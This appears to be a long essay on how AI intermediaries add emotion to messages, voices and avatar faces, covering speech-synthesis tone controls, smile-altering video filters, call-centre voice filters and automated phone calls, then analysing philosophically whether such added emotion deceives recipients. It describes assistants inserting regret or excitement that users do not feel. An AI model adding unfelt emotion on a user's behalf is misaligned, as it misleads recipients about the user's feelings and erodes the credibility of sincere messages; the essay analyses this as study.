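The tone matters a great deal to the listener. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much a sentence's wording reveals about the speaker's emotion and how much its sound reveals. They used *mutual information*, which measures how far one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

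information about the emotion = uncertainty before − uncertainty after seeing the text (or hearing the audio)

Researchers trained some models to identify the emotion in podcast sentences from transcripts and others to do so from recordings, with ten emotions to choose from. The recordings carried more than ten times as much information about emotion as the transcripts. The difference was 0.46 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The transcripts therefore supplied only about 0.05 bits or less. The ratio was similar for sarcasm, tested on 690 lines from television comedies. The words "I really love this place!", for example, can be sincere or sarcastic.

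These figures apply to single sentences heard or read in isolation. Earlier messages would make the text much more informative, and so might a stronger text model than the study's GPT-2, which is old and fairly small. The recordings also left about four-fifths of the uncertainty about emotion unresolved. Still, a system that has to choose a tone based on one typed sentence has very little evidence about how the user would have said it.

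### Where a synthetic voice gets its tone

The first choice is the voice itself, which already has an emotional tone. Google describes each of its 30 ready-made voices in a word, such as "Warm" for Sulafat, "Upbeat" for Puck, "Firm" for Kore and "Excitable" for Fenrir. The assistant's developer usually chooses the voice but can let the user choose. An assistant that uses Puck sounds upbeat by default, whether it is accepting an invitation or cancelling one.

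*PromptTTSD* (2026), a paper on generating spoken dialogue, distinguishes three ways to control delivery: fixed tags, a reference recording, and instructions in ordinary language. Current commercial systems can also infer a tone from the text without any of these.

#### Tone inferred from the text

Microsoft advertises high-definition voices that automatically detect emotion in the text and adjust their tone to match. Limebear, in *What are Audio Tags?*, says that ElevenLabs' latest model, Eleven v4, follows emotional cues and shifts of tone without a separate setting. Google advises developers to try the plain transcript first, because "most requests need no style instruction at all". When the developer gives no style instruction, the model picks the tone.

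*ProsodyLM* (2025) tested how well a speech model follows this kind of cue. The researchers added phrases such as "he said in a high voice" or "he said in a low voice" to ten neutral quotations, with similar pairs for speed and loudness. The model read every version in 20 voices. Between the paired versions, the pitch, speed and loudness of the quotations all changed in the direction the narration called for. This shows that the model can follow a description of a voice. Inferring a stranger's feelings from an everyday message is harder, and the test did not measure it.

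A system that infers emotion from text can also pick up emotion that another system added. Suppose a drafting assistant has expanded the user's four words into "I'm so sorry, I was really looking forward to Thursday!" A voice that matches its tone to the text will probably sound sorry too, based on regret that the first system made up. Asking for a neutral delivery may not fully prevent this. GarfieldHe warns developers that the wording of the text will strongly influence how a style sounds.

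The emotion in synthetic speech can also vary by chance. Microsoft's model has settings for how freely it samples among possible ways to continue the speech. The main one, temperature, ranges from 0.3 to 1.0 and defaults to 0.7. According to GarfieldHe, raising it together with two related settings makes the speech more expressive and emotionally varied, and lowering them makes it more predictable. A developer can therefore increase the emotional variation in every message without choosing an emotion for any of them. The same apology could sound more upset on Tuesday's call than on Monday's, even if the user is equally sorry on both.

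#### Tone copied from a recording

A reference recording gives the system a sample of the delivery it should imitate. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) describes one early method, in which the system reduces the recording to a *style vector*, a list of numbers that summarises how the person speaks. The system then uses this vector to scale and shift its internal representation of the new text, so that the generated speech roughly matches the delivery in the recording.

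A synthetic voice can take its words from one person and its emotional delivery from another. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants remember how a user sounded, combines transcripts written by the researchers with emotional delivery from a public collection of acted recordings. The method is imperfect. In an earlier round, a single listener accepted 91 of 104 clips, and the researchers caution that requesting an emotion does not measure whether the resulting speech expresses it.

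Whoever supplies the recording has the most influence over a copied voice's tone. This could well be the user, because several companies now offer to copy a customer's voice. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* promises a digital copy from seconds of audio, with the speaker's consent, and Google says its models rely on the reference audio first. If a user records a cheerful sample while setting up the assistant, some of that cheerfulness might carry over into a condolence call. The user agreed to have their voice copied, but probably didn't think of their mood during the recording as part of it.

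#### Tone set by a tag or an instruction

The model chooses the least expression on its own when developers give it explicit directions. Google lets developers apply a style such as "warm and enthusiastic" to a whole turn of speech, and insert a sigh, laugh or sob at an exact point in the transcript. ElevenLabs has similar tags in square brackets, and notes that even a light chuckle or a sigh of relief can "drastically change the meaning of a sentence". For example, an ordinary sigh after "I can't make Thursday" suggests regret, while a sigh of relief implies that the user never wanted to come.

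In a film script, a writer would add the tags. In an automated assistant, they may come from a developer who wrote one instruction months ago, or from a language model that adds them as it drafts. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* describes controls that put the developer in the "director's chair", and the developer is in fact in charge. The user the voice speaks for may never see the tags.

For voice agents that talk over many turns, Google recommends leaving the style empty or using one short instruction, such as "casual, friendly", for the whole conversation, because long instructions make the voice drift. But a developer who follows this advice gives the same friendliness to a user who is delighted with a plumber and a user who is about to complain. Polished text has the same problem, since messages from people in different moods end up sounding alike.

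### Faces generated from sound

Avatar makers have two main ways to get facial movements, and Meta's *Face Tracking in Movement SDK for OpenXR* covers both. The Quest Pro headset tracks the wearer's face with inward-facing cameras. The Quest 2 and Quest 3 have no such cameras, so their software estimates the movements from microphone audio. Both methods produce a set of named movements, such as raising an eyebrow or wrinkling the nose, each with a strength, which are then applied to the avatar's face.

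An avatar's expression comes mostly from the wearer's own facial movements when cameras track them, while the microphone method leaves much more to the model. Meta's earlier software, from 2015, animated only the lips, whose movements depend closely on the sounds a person is making. UploadVR's *Watch Meta's New 'Audio To Expression' Quest SDK Feature In Action* says its replacement also produces "plausible" movements of the cheeks, eyelids and eyebrows. Meta's *Foster Meaningful Connections and Interactions with Audio To Expression* claims that users' expressions will be more "indicative of their emotions" while they speak, laugh or cough.

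A plausible expression can still be inaccurate. The voice carries evidence about how the wearer feels, so matching a lively voice with lively eyebrows will often be right. But a wearer who frowns while keeping their voice pleasant will appear to others with a pleasant face. According to VR & AR Wiki's *Face tracking*, sound-driven avatars also can't reproduce a silent smile or a raised eyebrow, so a listener who smiles at a friend's story may appear unmoved.

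The chip company NVIDIA's system *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) animates a face from any speech, in any voice or language, and fast enough for live conversation. Combined with a companion program called Audio2Emotion, it lets avatars show various emotions without anyone specifying them by hand. Since it accepts any speech, the speech can itself be synthetic. A complete chain might then run as follows for the Thursday message:

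1. The user types "Can't make Thursday. Friday?"
2. A language model adds an apology and some disappointment.
3. A speech model detects the disappointment in the text and speaks in a sorry tone.
4. An animation model detects the sorry tone in the audio and gives the avatar a sad face.

The recipient now sees and hears regret in the words, the voice and the face, which seem to confirm one another. In a person, that agreement would be fairly good evidence of real feeling. Here all three signs come from the language model's guess in step 2, and the later models had no further information about the user.

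### Filters that alter a live expression

That chain doesn't use the user's face or voice. A *filter* instead takes an expression that a person is producing at that moment and changes it before it reaches the recipient. The sound-driven headset avatar falls between the two, since it transmits a real voice with a generated face.

How a filter changes an expression also matters. Suppose software rates the smiles on three faces at 0 (no smile), 0.2 and 0.6. A filter that multiplies by 1.5 turns these ratings into 0, 0.3 and 0.9, so the unsmiling face stays that way. A filter that adds 0.1 turns them into 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, which gives that face a slight smile. In the terms used earlier for text, multiplying only strengthens a feeling, whereas adding can also insert one. Experimenters have tested both kinds of filter on live conversations.

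Filters can also remove feeling. In February 2026, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank launched SoftVoice to protect call-centre workers from abusive customers. According to SoftBank (2026), the software analyses features such as pitch and intensity during the call and makes an aggressive tone calmer before the operator hears it, without changing the words. In the company's tests, an index of perceived anger fell by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling time. SoftBank gives no sample size, and a 30% reduction leaves much of the anger audible.

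The software here serves the recipient's employer, and the caller doesn't choose how they come across. SoftBank has a serious reason for this, because customer harassment is a recognised problem in Japan and the government requires companies to take measures against it from October 2026. The operator is also much more likely to know about the filter than a person on a video date is to know about one.

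SoftBank stresses that SoftVoice keeps the content of complaints intact. It does keep the words, but listeners learn much about a caller's emotion from tone, as the podcast study suggests. An operator who hears "I've been waiting three weeks" in a calm voice may reasonably decide that the matter isn't urgent. SoftBank (2024) described this effect more directly when it announced that it was developing the system, which it then called "Emotion Canceling".

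### What altered smiles do to the people who see them

The best evidence about recipients comes from two experiments in which researchers altered people's smiles during live conversations. For the earlier one, *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, Oh, Bailenson and colleagues (2016) recruited 158 people at an American university and paired each with a stranger of the same gender. The partners talked through cartoonish avatars while cameras tracked their faces. The pairs played a guessing game, then had up to ten minutes to get to know each other, either through the avatars or, if both agreed, in person.

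Some pairs saw each other's actual smiles, as the cameras tracked them. Others saw the smiles multiplied by 1.5. A third group had avatars with a fixed, slight smile and a mouth that only opened and closed. The averages below cover the 145 participants in the final analysis.

| Measure | Mouth opens and closes | Actual smile | Enlarged smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (1–5) | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.95 |
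| Sense of being with the partner (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.50 | 4.95 |
| Positive words when describing the conversation | 3.59% | 2.99% | 4.31% |
| Liking for the partner (1–7) | 5.60 | 5.48 | 5.80 |

Enlarged smiles improved each of the first three measures by roughly half a standard deviation compared with actual smiles, which is a moderate effect. Liking was also higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Pairs with enlarged smiles didn't choose to stay on the avatar system longer.

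Tracking people's real expressions brought no significant benefit on any of these measures over the simplest avatar, which had a fixed faint smile. On this evidence, a company that judged its avatars by how pleasant users found the conversation would have little reason to reproduce faces faithfully and some reason to exaggerate their smiles.

Participants agreed more strongly that their partner's avatar had smiled when the software enlarged the smile (an average of 6.43 out of 7, compared with 5.24), but they apparently took the smile to be their partner's own. When the researchers asked what the study was about, only four people gave answers suggesting that they had noticed anything odd about the expressions, and the researchers excluded them. An open question may miss people with a vague suspicion, so more than four people probably noticed.

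In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) studied real faces instead of cartoons, and dates instead of small talk. Thirty-one single heterosexual people, with an average age of 22, went on a total of 60 four-minute video dates. Software tracked each face and shifted its smile up or down by a fixed, subtle amount throughout the date. On some dates it shifted both smiles the same way, and on others it raised one and lowered the other. Participants saw their partner's altered face but not their own. They rated each partner on seven-point scales from a photograph before the date, and again afterwards.

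When the software had raised a partner's smile, participants believed more strongly that the partner wanted to see them again. The difference was 0.33, with a standard error of 0.13, after adjusting for how generous each rater was and how well liked each partner was. The software caused this difference, not the partner's actual wish to meet again. This is the study's most relevant result for emotional signals because it concerns what people believed about someone else's feelings.

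Participants' own attraction was highest when the software increased both smiles, and clearly lower when it increased one and reduced the other (d > 0.55, again a moderate effect). They also rated conversations as better when the software changed both smiles in the same direction, even when it reduced them.

Altering a person's face affected the ratings they gave even though they couldn't see the change, presumably because their partner saw it and responded. Other results also suggest that the filter changed how people behaved. Men's voices shifted in resonance when the woman they were talking to had a raised smile instead of a lowered one. Couples' real expressions were more closely synchronized when the software had lowered both smiles, perhaps because each person was trying harder to connect with a partner who seemed unenthusiastic. An added signal can therefore create a wrong impression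 of one person and also change the rest of the conversation, including what people really feel.

None of the participants consciously detected the manipulation, even after the researchers told them that some faces had been altered and asked whether this had happened on their date. They also didn't rate raised smiles as significantly smilier. They drew conclusions from a signal they couldn't report having seen, so it is hard to imagine how they could have corrected for it.

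With 31 people in the study, the size of each effect is uncertain. The study raised or lowered every smile, so the 0.33 is the gap between an added smile and a reduced one. An added smile might have a smaller effect compared with an unaltered face, since part of the gap may come from lowered smiles making people seem cold. The participants in both experiments were also strangers. A spouse who knows the other person's usual smile might be more likely to notice the change, or might read more into the smile.

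Neither dater had asked for the better smile or knew about it. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call this the "most dystopic scenario" for such filters, in which an outside party secretly controls how two people see each other. The participants had, however, agreed to take part in an experiment, and the researchers explained the manipulation at the end. In the University of Glasgow's announcement, *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024), the team suggested that face and voice filters may need clear ethical guidelines, as deepfakes did.

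### Software that makes phone calls

Public argument about synthetic expression largely began in May 2018, when Google played recordings of Duplex at its developer conference. Duplex telephoned businesses for its users, and in the recordings it booked a haircut and asked a restaurant about a table. It said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person, and the employees who answered gave no sign of realising they were talking to a machine. Google's engineers explained that the hesitations made the speech sound more natural and filled pauses while the system was processing.

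Duplex impressed many people, but critics objected that Google had built a machine to pass as human without telling the person on the other end of the call. Within days, Google said Duplex would identify itself.

The "um" conveyed hesitation more than feeling, and when it covered a processing delay, the employee could correctly infer from it that an answer was coming. The objection was mainly about whether the speaker was a human or a machine, and announcing that the call is automated answers it. The announcement doesn't settle whether a warm "thank you so much" later in the call reflects anything about the person on whose behalf the system is calling.

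Google's current service uses Duplex technology to phone American shops and other local businesses. In Tom's Guide's *I couldn’t find a Labubu toy anywhere*, a reporter had it track down a popular collectible toy. According to Google (2025, updated July 2026), the user searches for a product nearby, asks Google to confirm that it is in stock, answers a few questions about what they want, and chooses to receive a summary by text or email. Google then makes the calls. According to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*, each call opens with an announcement that an automated Google system is calling on behalf of a user, and businesses can opt out.

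None of the steps Google lists lets the user choose how the caller sounds. Google decides the voice and its manner, although it is calling on the user's behalf. This hardly matters for a question about stock, because a shop assistant is unlikely to care how the customer feels about a toy. It would matter more if the same kind of agent phoned a friend of the user's to cancel dinner.

The summary sent back to the user can also leave out feeling. A shop assistant who has answered the same question from five automated callers may sound fed up, but the user only gets a text saying that the toy is out of stock.

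Adding hesitations to synthetic speech is now ordinary practice. Google advises developers who use its speech models to write them into the transcript for the most natural results, and gives the example "Oh uh yeah I think... hm, so that's interesting". The words "that's interesting" go further than Duplex's "um" did, because someone who hears them from an agent calling for its user could reasonably conclude that somebody was interested.

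## Does added emotion deceive the recipient?

An automated caller's "that's interesting" could convince a shop assistant that a customer was interested when none was. That false belief alone doesn't mean anyone lied to the shop assistant, or even deceived them, because philosophers define lying and deception quite narrowly and disagree about their limits.

### Lying, deceiving and misleading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying, though no definition is universally accepted. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Suppose the user in the Thursday example had been dreading the meeting, but read the assistant's draft and sent it, intending the recipient to believe the line "I was really looking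 forward to Thursday." That line would meet all four conditions, so by this definition the user would have lied.

The exclamation mark can't be a lie on this definition, because it states nothing. The same is true of a fake smile or an interjection, so a user whose avatar looks falsely heartbroken isn't lying through its expression. But deceiving doesn't require a statement. On the traditional definition, people deceive someone when they intentionally cause a false belief that they know or believe to be false, and any kind of emotional signal can do that. One of the Encyclopedia's examples is posting a smiley face about news that one is unhappy about.

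A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief. A lie can therefore fail to deceive because it turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner thinks this is false, but the comrade has in fact gone there. Similarly, if an assistant adds an emotion to a user's message and happens to guess the user's feelings correctly, the recipient's belief about those feelings is true.

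Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether on purpose or by accident. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that people can deceive without meaning to. Part of the dispute over whether AI deceives is therefore only about which word to use.

### What an apology expresses

"I'm so sorry" is harder to classify than either the claim about Thursday or the exclamation mark. The philosopher John Searle sorted the things people do by speaking into five classes in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Statements commit the speaker to something being true. Apologies, thanks, condolences and congratulations are *expressives*, whose point is to express a mental state about something both sides take for granted.

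Searle explains the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper tries to make his trolley match his list, while the detective tries to make his list match the trolley. Statements work like the detective's list, and requests and promises work like the shopper's. An apology works like neither. Someone who apologises for stepping on your toe isn't informing you that they stepped on it.

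A speech act's *sincerity condition* is the mental state it expresses, which for an apology is regret. An apology made without regret is still an apology, and on Searle's account it still expresses regret, though insincerely, which is why "I apologise, but I don't regret it" sounds odd.

Mitchell Green defines expression more strictly. Witek (2021) explains in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts* that Green thinks people express a feeling only if they actually have it and something they do both *signals* and *shows* it. A signal is something designed, by evolution or by people, to convey information, which may be false. Showing a feeling means giving evidence that lets others know about it. A sincere smile does both, but an insincere one signals happiness and can't show it, so it only appears to express happiness.

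Green's definition raises a problem for added emotion even when the principal has the feeling. His example of a natural signal is a brightly coloured poisonous frog, whose colour shows that it is poisonous only if colour and poison go together often enough in its population. If an assistant writes "I'm so sorry" for everybody, the phrase is no evidence that any particular user is sorry, including the users who are. And if the assistant sends the message unsupervised, writing those words wasn't the user's act.

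Andreas Stokke's account of insincerity is broader than Searle's. *Authentic Speech and Insincerity* (Unnsteinsson, 2023) summarises it as communicating an attitude that the speaker lacks. For exclamations, questions and commands, Stokke's chapter *Communicating Attitudes* proposes that speakers are insincere unless they consciously intend to avoid conveying something that doesn't match their attitudes. A user who approves "How exciting!" without caring whether it matches their feelings seems insincere by this standard, even if the news turns out to excite them.

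### The argument in four premises

The case for calling added emotion deceptive runs as follows:

1. The added signal indicates to the recipient that the principal feels something.
2. The principal doesn't feel it, or the intermediary has no evidence that they do.
3. The recipient comes to believe that the principal feels it.
4. Somebody intends the recipient to believe this, or is reckless about whether it is true.
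5. Therefore, the added signal deceives the recipient.

Being reckless here means seeing a real chance that the belief will be false and going ahead anyway. Each premise is true of some messages and false of others, so the argument can't show that added emotion always deceives, but it can help identify the messages in which it does.

### Courtesy that deceives nobody

The oldest objection to the first premise is that polite words don't indicate feelings. Immanuel Kant made it in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he writes that courtesy, affability and hospitality produce a "beautiful illusion" of virtue that is not deceptive "since everyone knows how it must be taken". Gregory examines this passage closely in *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved* and notes that Patrick Frierson connects it with Kant's discussion of politeness and moral illusion in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point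 of View*.

This is a good defence of "kind regards", but it only works if the recipient knows the convention. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home". This is a lie if the servant expects the visitor to take it literally, but not if the servant believes the visitor will understand it as a kind of code for "Madam would rather not see you". An assistant writing to a child or to somebody from another country can't assume that the recipient knows the code.

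A white lie, unlike a courtesy, works only if it is believed. When a husband who dislikes his wife's new dress tells her it looks good, the answer pleases her only if she believes him. This suggests a rough test for added emotion: would the words still serve their purpose if the recipient didn't believe them? "Kind regards" would still close the email. "I was really looking forward to Thursday" would still have some value as a polite gesture, but most of the comfort comes from thinking it might be true.

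Kant was less certain about such cases than his remarks on courtesy suggest. Elsewhere in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he asks what to say to an author who wants to know whether you liked his work, but doesn't answer. A philosopher writing on AskPhilosophers takes this as a sign that Kant wasn't convinced people must never mislead the author.

AI also weakens a second part of Kant's defence. He valued courtesies partly because people who practise them try to bring the illusion closer to the truth, and so come to care more about virtue. A person who makes an effort to sound kind may become a little kinder, but someone whose assistant does it for them makes no such effort. Kant also thought that courtesy obliges others to respond in kind. This part of his defence may survive automation, since smart replies made conversations warmer on both sides.

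### Expressing a feeling without claiming to have it

Another objection to the first premise is that "I'm so sorry" expresses regret but doesn't claim anything. On this view, an apology isn't a report about the apologiser's mind, so it can't be a false report.

That might show that an insincere apology isn't a lie, but it could still deceive. People can deceive without claiming anything, for example by smiling or by wearing a wig or a wedding ring. The objection also works better for some wordings than others. If someone writes "I apologise", it would be strange to reply "That's false", because writing those words is how they apologise. But "No, you're not" is an ordinary reply to "I'm so sorry", so that phrase seems to be partly an apology and partly a report of how the writer feels.

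Philosophers have trouble fitting utterances like "I apologise" into definitions of lying. Stokke defines lying as saying something one believes to be false and proposing that everyone in the conversation accept it. Marsili (2021), in *Lies, Common Ground and Performative Utterances*, argues that this definition draws the wrong distinctions when such utterances are insincere. Stokke (2017), in *Non-Declaratives, Indirect Speech Acts, and Insincerity*, treats exclamations, questions and commands as putting forward the information that the speaker has a certain attitude. If that is right, "How exciting!" gives the recipient information about the sender, even though it isn't a statement.

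The objection does identify a difference in how much trust statements and emotional signals invite. Several philosophers, including Charles Fried, think that lying is a breach of trust because anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. Someone who adds an exclamation mark makes no such promise, so a recipient who relied on it would have less to complain about than one who relied on a sentence. This difference may matter less with voices and faces. People often treat a catch in the voice as better evidence than words because they assume it is hard to fake, so a synthetic voice might deceive more effectively than a written claim, even without a promise.

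### When the assistant has no evidence

The second premise covers two cases that support different conclusions. If the principal doesn't feel the emotion, the recipient's belief is false and the message may have deceived them. If the intermediary just has no evidence of the emotion, the belief could still be true, in which case the recipient hasn't been deceived. The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion, because adding "so sorry" without evidence deceives only the recipients whose senders aren't sorry.

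Lack of evidence is still relevant to blame. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea what condition it is in, and the bridge is dangerous. Thomas Carson revised the traditional definition to cover this case. On his version, someone deceives if they intentionally cause a false belief without believing it to be true, even if they don't believe it is false. A company whose assistant tells people that its users are heartbroken is in roughly Michael's position.

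A defender of the assistant might reply that it sometimes has evidence of the user's feelings. If the user had told another friend "can't wait for Thursday!" and the assistant could read that message, the second premise would be false for that user.

Another reply is that the message itself may create the feeling. Witek argues that some thoughts exist only because people express them in conversation. A user who reads "I'm so sorry" in the draft might realise that they ought to be sorry, and feel sorry before sending it. This seems possible for regret, but not for "I was really looking forward to Thursday", which describes how the user felt before the assistant wrote anything. The message also can't create a feeling in a user who never reads it.

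### Whether recipients already discount the words

The third premise is an empirical claim that one could reasonably doubt. Hundreds of millions of people use AI to write, so recipients might already be suspicious of warm words. The best test is the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in the preprint *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025).

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar had 647 Americans read one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you message from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four. Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written the email unaided, a second that a chatbot had generated all of it, and a third only that they couldn't know which was true. They told the fourth group nothing about AI, as is usual when people receive an email.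 Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, authenticity, thoughtfulness and skill, and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Either is possible | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word of the message. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. They guessed that only 34% of the people close to them had ever done so.

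The "either is possible" group allows an estimate of how suspicious people become when somebody raises the possibility. Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader mixes the two certain impressions in proportion to how likely each seems:

suspicion = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 19%

The estimate for the friend's thank-you message was 18%. These figures depend on the assumption. Zhu and Molnar point out that people might suspect AI more than this and still give Alex the benefit of the doubt, because falsely accusing a friend seems worse than being naive. But a recipient who suspects AI and decides to trust the message is still relying on it.

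The experiment is limited evidence about feelings. The emails were imaginary, and the score combines sincerity with traits like intelligence, so it doesn't directly measure whether people believed Alex was grateful. Some of the anger at AI was about the lack of effort. The data are from 2024, and recipients may have become more suspicious since then, although the participants who knew most about AI were no more sceptical than the rest.

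### How much a warm apology tells the recipient

Even one person using an assistant can mislead a recipient. When many people use assistants, the meaning of a warm apology changes for everyone, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much.

Suppose 100 people each owe somebody an apology, and 30 of them feel real remorse. Left to themselves, 80% of the remorseful people write warmly, and so do 20% of the others. That makes 24 warm apologies from remorseful people and 14 from the rest, so the probability that a warm apology comes from a remorseful person is

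24 ÷ (24 + 14) = 0.63

Now half of the senders in each group start using an assistant that makes 80% of apologies warm, whatever the sender feels. Nothing changes for the remorseful, who already wrote warmly 80% of the time, and they still send 24. Of the 70 others, the 35 without an assistant send 7 warm apologies and the 35 with one send 28. The probability becomes

24 ÷ (24 + 7 + 28) = 0.41

A recipient who doesn't know about the assistants still believes a warm apology has a 0.63 probability of being remorseful. They would expect about 37 of the 59 warm apologies to be remorseful, but only 24 are.

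| Senders using the assistant | Warm apologies per 100 | Remorse, given a warm apology | Remorse, given a plain apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Half | 59 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| All | 80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Once everyone uses the assistant, a warm apology tells the recipient nothing beyond the 30% they could have assumed without reading it.

The level of suspicion Zhu and Molnar estimated would correct only part of the error. If recipients think there is a 19% chance that a warm apology came from the assistant, they should put the probability of remorse at about 0.57 (0.19 × 0.30 + 0.81 × 0.63). But in the example, 40 of the 59 warm apologies (68%) involve the assistant.

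A fully informed recipient would put the chance that a warm apology is remorseful at 0.41 and be right on average, so the assistants would no longer deceive them about apologies in general. But nineteen of the warm apologies come from people who wrote unaided, and for those the right figure is still 0.63. The recipient can't tell which apologies these are and has to doubt them all equally, so remorseful people who write their own apologies lose credibility because of what other people's assistants do.

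Zhu and Molnar use signalling theory to explain why AI could make written messages less credible. A signal is more credible when it takes effort to send, as a handwritten apology does. Green similarly thinks that apologies and other expressive speech acts work because they are hard to fake. An AI assistant lets anyone send warm words with almost no effort, including people who feel no remorse.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the assistant ignores what the sender feels. A real assistant sees the draft, which often contains some evidence of remorse, and an assistant that responded accurately to that evidence would keep the figure close to 0.63. Some polishing tools would make warm apologies rarer, because they tend to remove words like "so" and "really". Nobody has measured these probabilities for real apologies.

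The same calculation makes Kant's point about courtesy more precise. An added signal can do little damage to recipients' beliefs if they could already learn almost nothing from it. Suppose that 30% of the people who email you feel warmly towards you, and that 95% of these and 90% of the others sign off with "kind regards". Seeing the phrase then raises the probability that a sender feels warmly towards you only from 30% to 31%. If half of the senders get an assistant that always adds it, the probability still rounds to 31%.

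### Who the deceiver would be

The fourth premise requires someone who intends to deceive, or who is at least reckless. A sceptic can object that a language model has no intentions and no conscience to ignore, so it can't deceive a recipient, just as red light can't deceive someone about the colour of a white wall.

When a user reads the message, knows it is false and sends it to be believed, the objection doesn't matter, because the user is the deceiver and the assistant is a tool. The Encyclopedia notes that people can lie through things that aren't persons, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. A user who skims the draft and presses "send" is harder to judge. They may not intend to deceive, but they are reckless if they know that the assistant tends to exaggerate emotion and don't check the draft for it.

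If the assistant sends messages unsupervised, there may be no person who thinks about the particular message. The user may still be deceiving the recipient if they told the assistant to sound regretful whenever it cancels something, knowing that some cancellations would be a relief. Otherwise, the most likely deceiver is the company that built the assistant. The company doesn't know how this user feels, but it can know that its product will express remorse for many people who feel none. In the apology example, 28 of the 40 warm apologies that involve the assistant express remorse the user doesn't feel.

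One of the Encyclopedia's examples suggests that a company can deceive a recipient it has never heard of, about a user it knows nothing about. A reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce adds a fake one so that Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and phones Alyce to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce can't know which one Evelyn is looking at, yet the philosopher Annette Barnes counts this as deception. A company that knowingly adds fake remorse to a world that already contains real remorse is doing something similar, though Alyce wanted Evelyn to believe she was seeing a rabbit, and the company may only want its users to like their drafts.

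Some definitions of deception don't require intention. Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deceiving includes unintentional cases, and David Livingstone Smith defines even lying as behaviour whose function is to give others false information. Biologists speak this way about mimicry. A harmless animal with the warning colours of a poisonous one intends nothing, but it has those colours because they fool predators.

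The comparison with mimicry isn't exact. A harmless frog's bright colours help it only because they mislead. An assistant that learned to sound warm because people rated warm drafts highly would have received the same ratings when the warmth was accurate, so its training didn't favour false warmth over true warmth. It adds warmth regardless of what the user feels, which is closer to recklessness than to mimicry.

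If no person intended the false belief or was reckless about it, most philosophers would say that the message misled the recipient but nobody deceived them. The belief is just as false either way, but the distinction affects whether the recipient has anyone to blame.

### Four messages

**"Kind regards."** The first premise fails here because the phrase is a conventional courtesy, and senders don't normally want recipients to read any feeling into it. Unnsteinsson calls an assertion *insincere* if the speaker doesn't believe it, and *fake* if the speaker doesn't want the hearer to believe it. If we extend these terms to sign-offs, "kind regards" is often both, yet it deceives nobody. The same reasoning doesn't apply if an assistant changes the phrase to "with much love."

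"I'm sorry for your loss" is close to a formula, and a bereaved person who receives forty such condolence notes probably doesn't read each one as a measure of grief. They may still care that each sender thought of them. An assistant that writes and sends the note by itself gives the false impression that its user thought of them, even if the user would have been sad. If it sends "I was heartbroken to hear about your mother" before its user has seen the news, the sentence is false, because the user doesn't yet know about the death.

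Zhu and Molnar's thank-you email is the nearest tested case, since it also came from a close friend and people valued it partly for the effort the friend had made. One participant, on learning that a chatbot had written it, said they would have been "very upset and hurt". But that participant was reacting to the missing effort. A user who feels grief and asks for help with the wording isn't deceiving anyone about the grief.

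All four premises can easily hold for an apology. An apology is sincere only if the person apologizing feels regret. Recipients look for that regret and often decide whether to forgive based on it. In an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher that Zhu and Molnar describe, people rated an apology as less sincere and were less willing to forgive when they knew the writer had used AI. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. This suggests that people object more when the AI might have supplied the regret.

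How much the deception matters depends on the offence. Someone who wrongly believes that a friend is "so sorry" about a minor offence loses very little. Someone who takes back a partner because of remorse that the partner's assistant added to an apology may be making a serious mistake, since they are probably counting on the partner not to repeat the offence.

**Excitement in a job application.** Recruiters seem to recognize "I'm thrilled to apply" as a formula. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay and know that the other does too. He argues that neither is lying, because neither vouches for the truth of what they say. If recruiters and applicants understand professed excitement in the same way, an assistant that adds it deceives nobody.

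Zhu and Molnar's results give some reason to doubt that recruiters are so sceptical. The cover letter had the lowest estimated suspicion of their four emails, at 14%. Only about 40 people read each email in each condition, so the differences between emails may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that readers discounted the cover letter more than the friend's email. The participants were also members of the public, and professional recruiters might be more sceptical.

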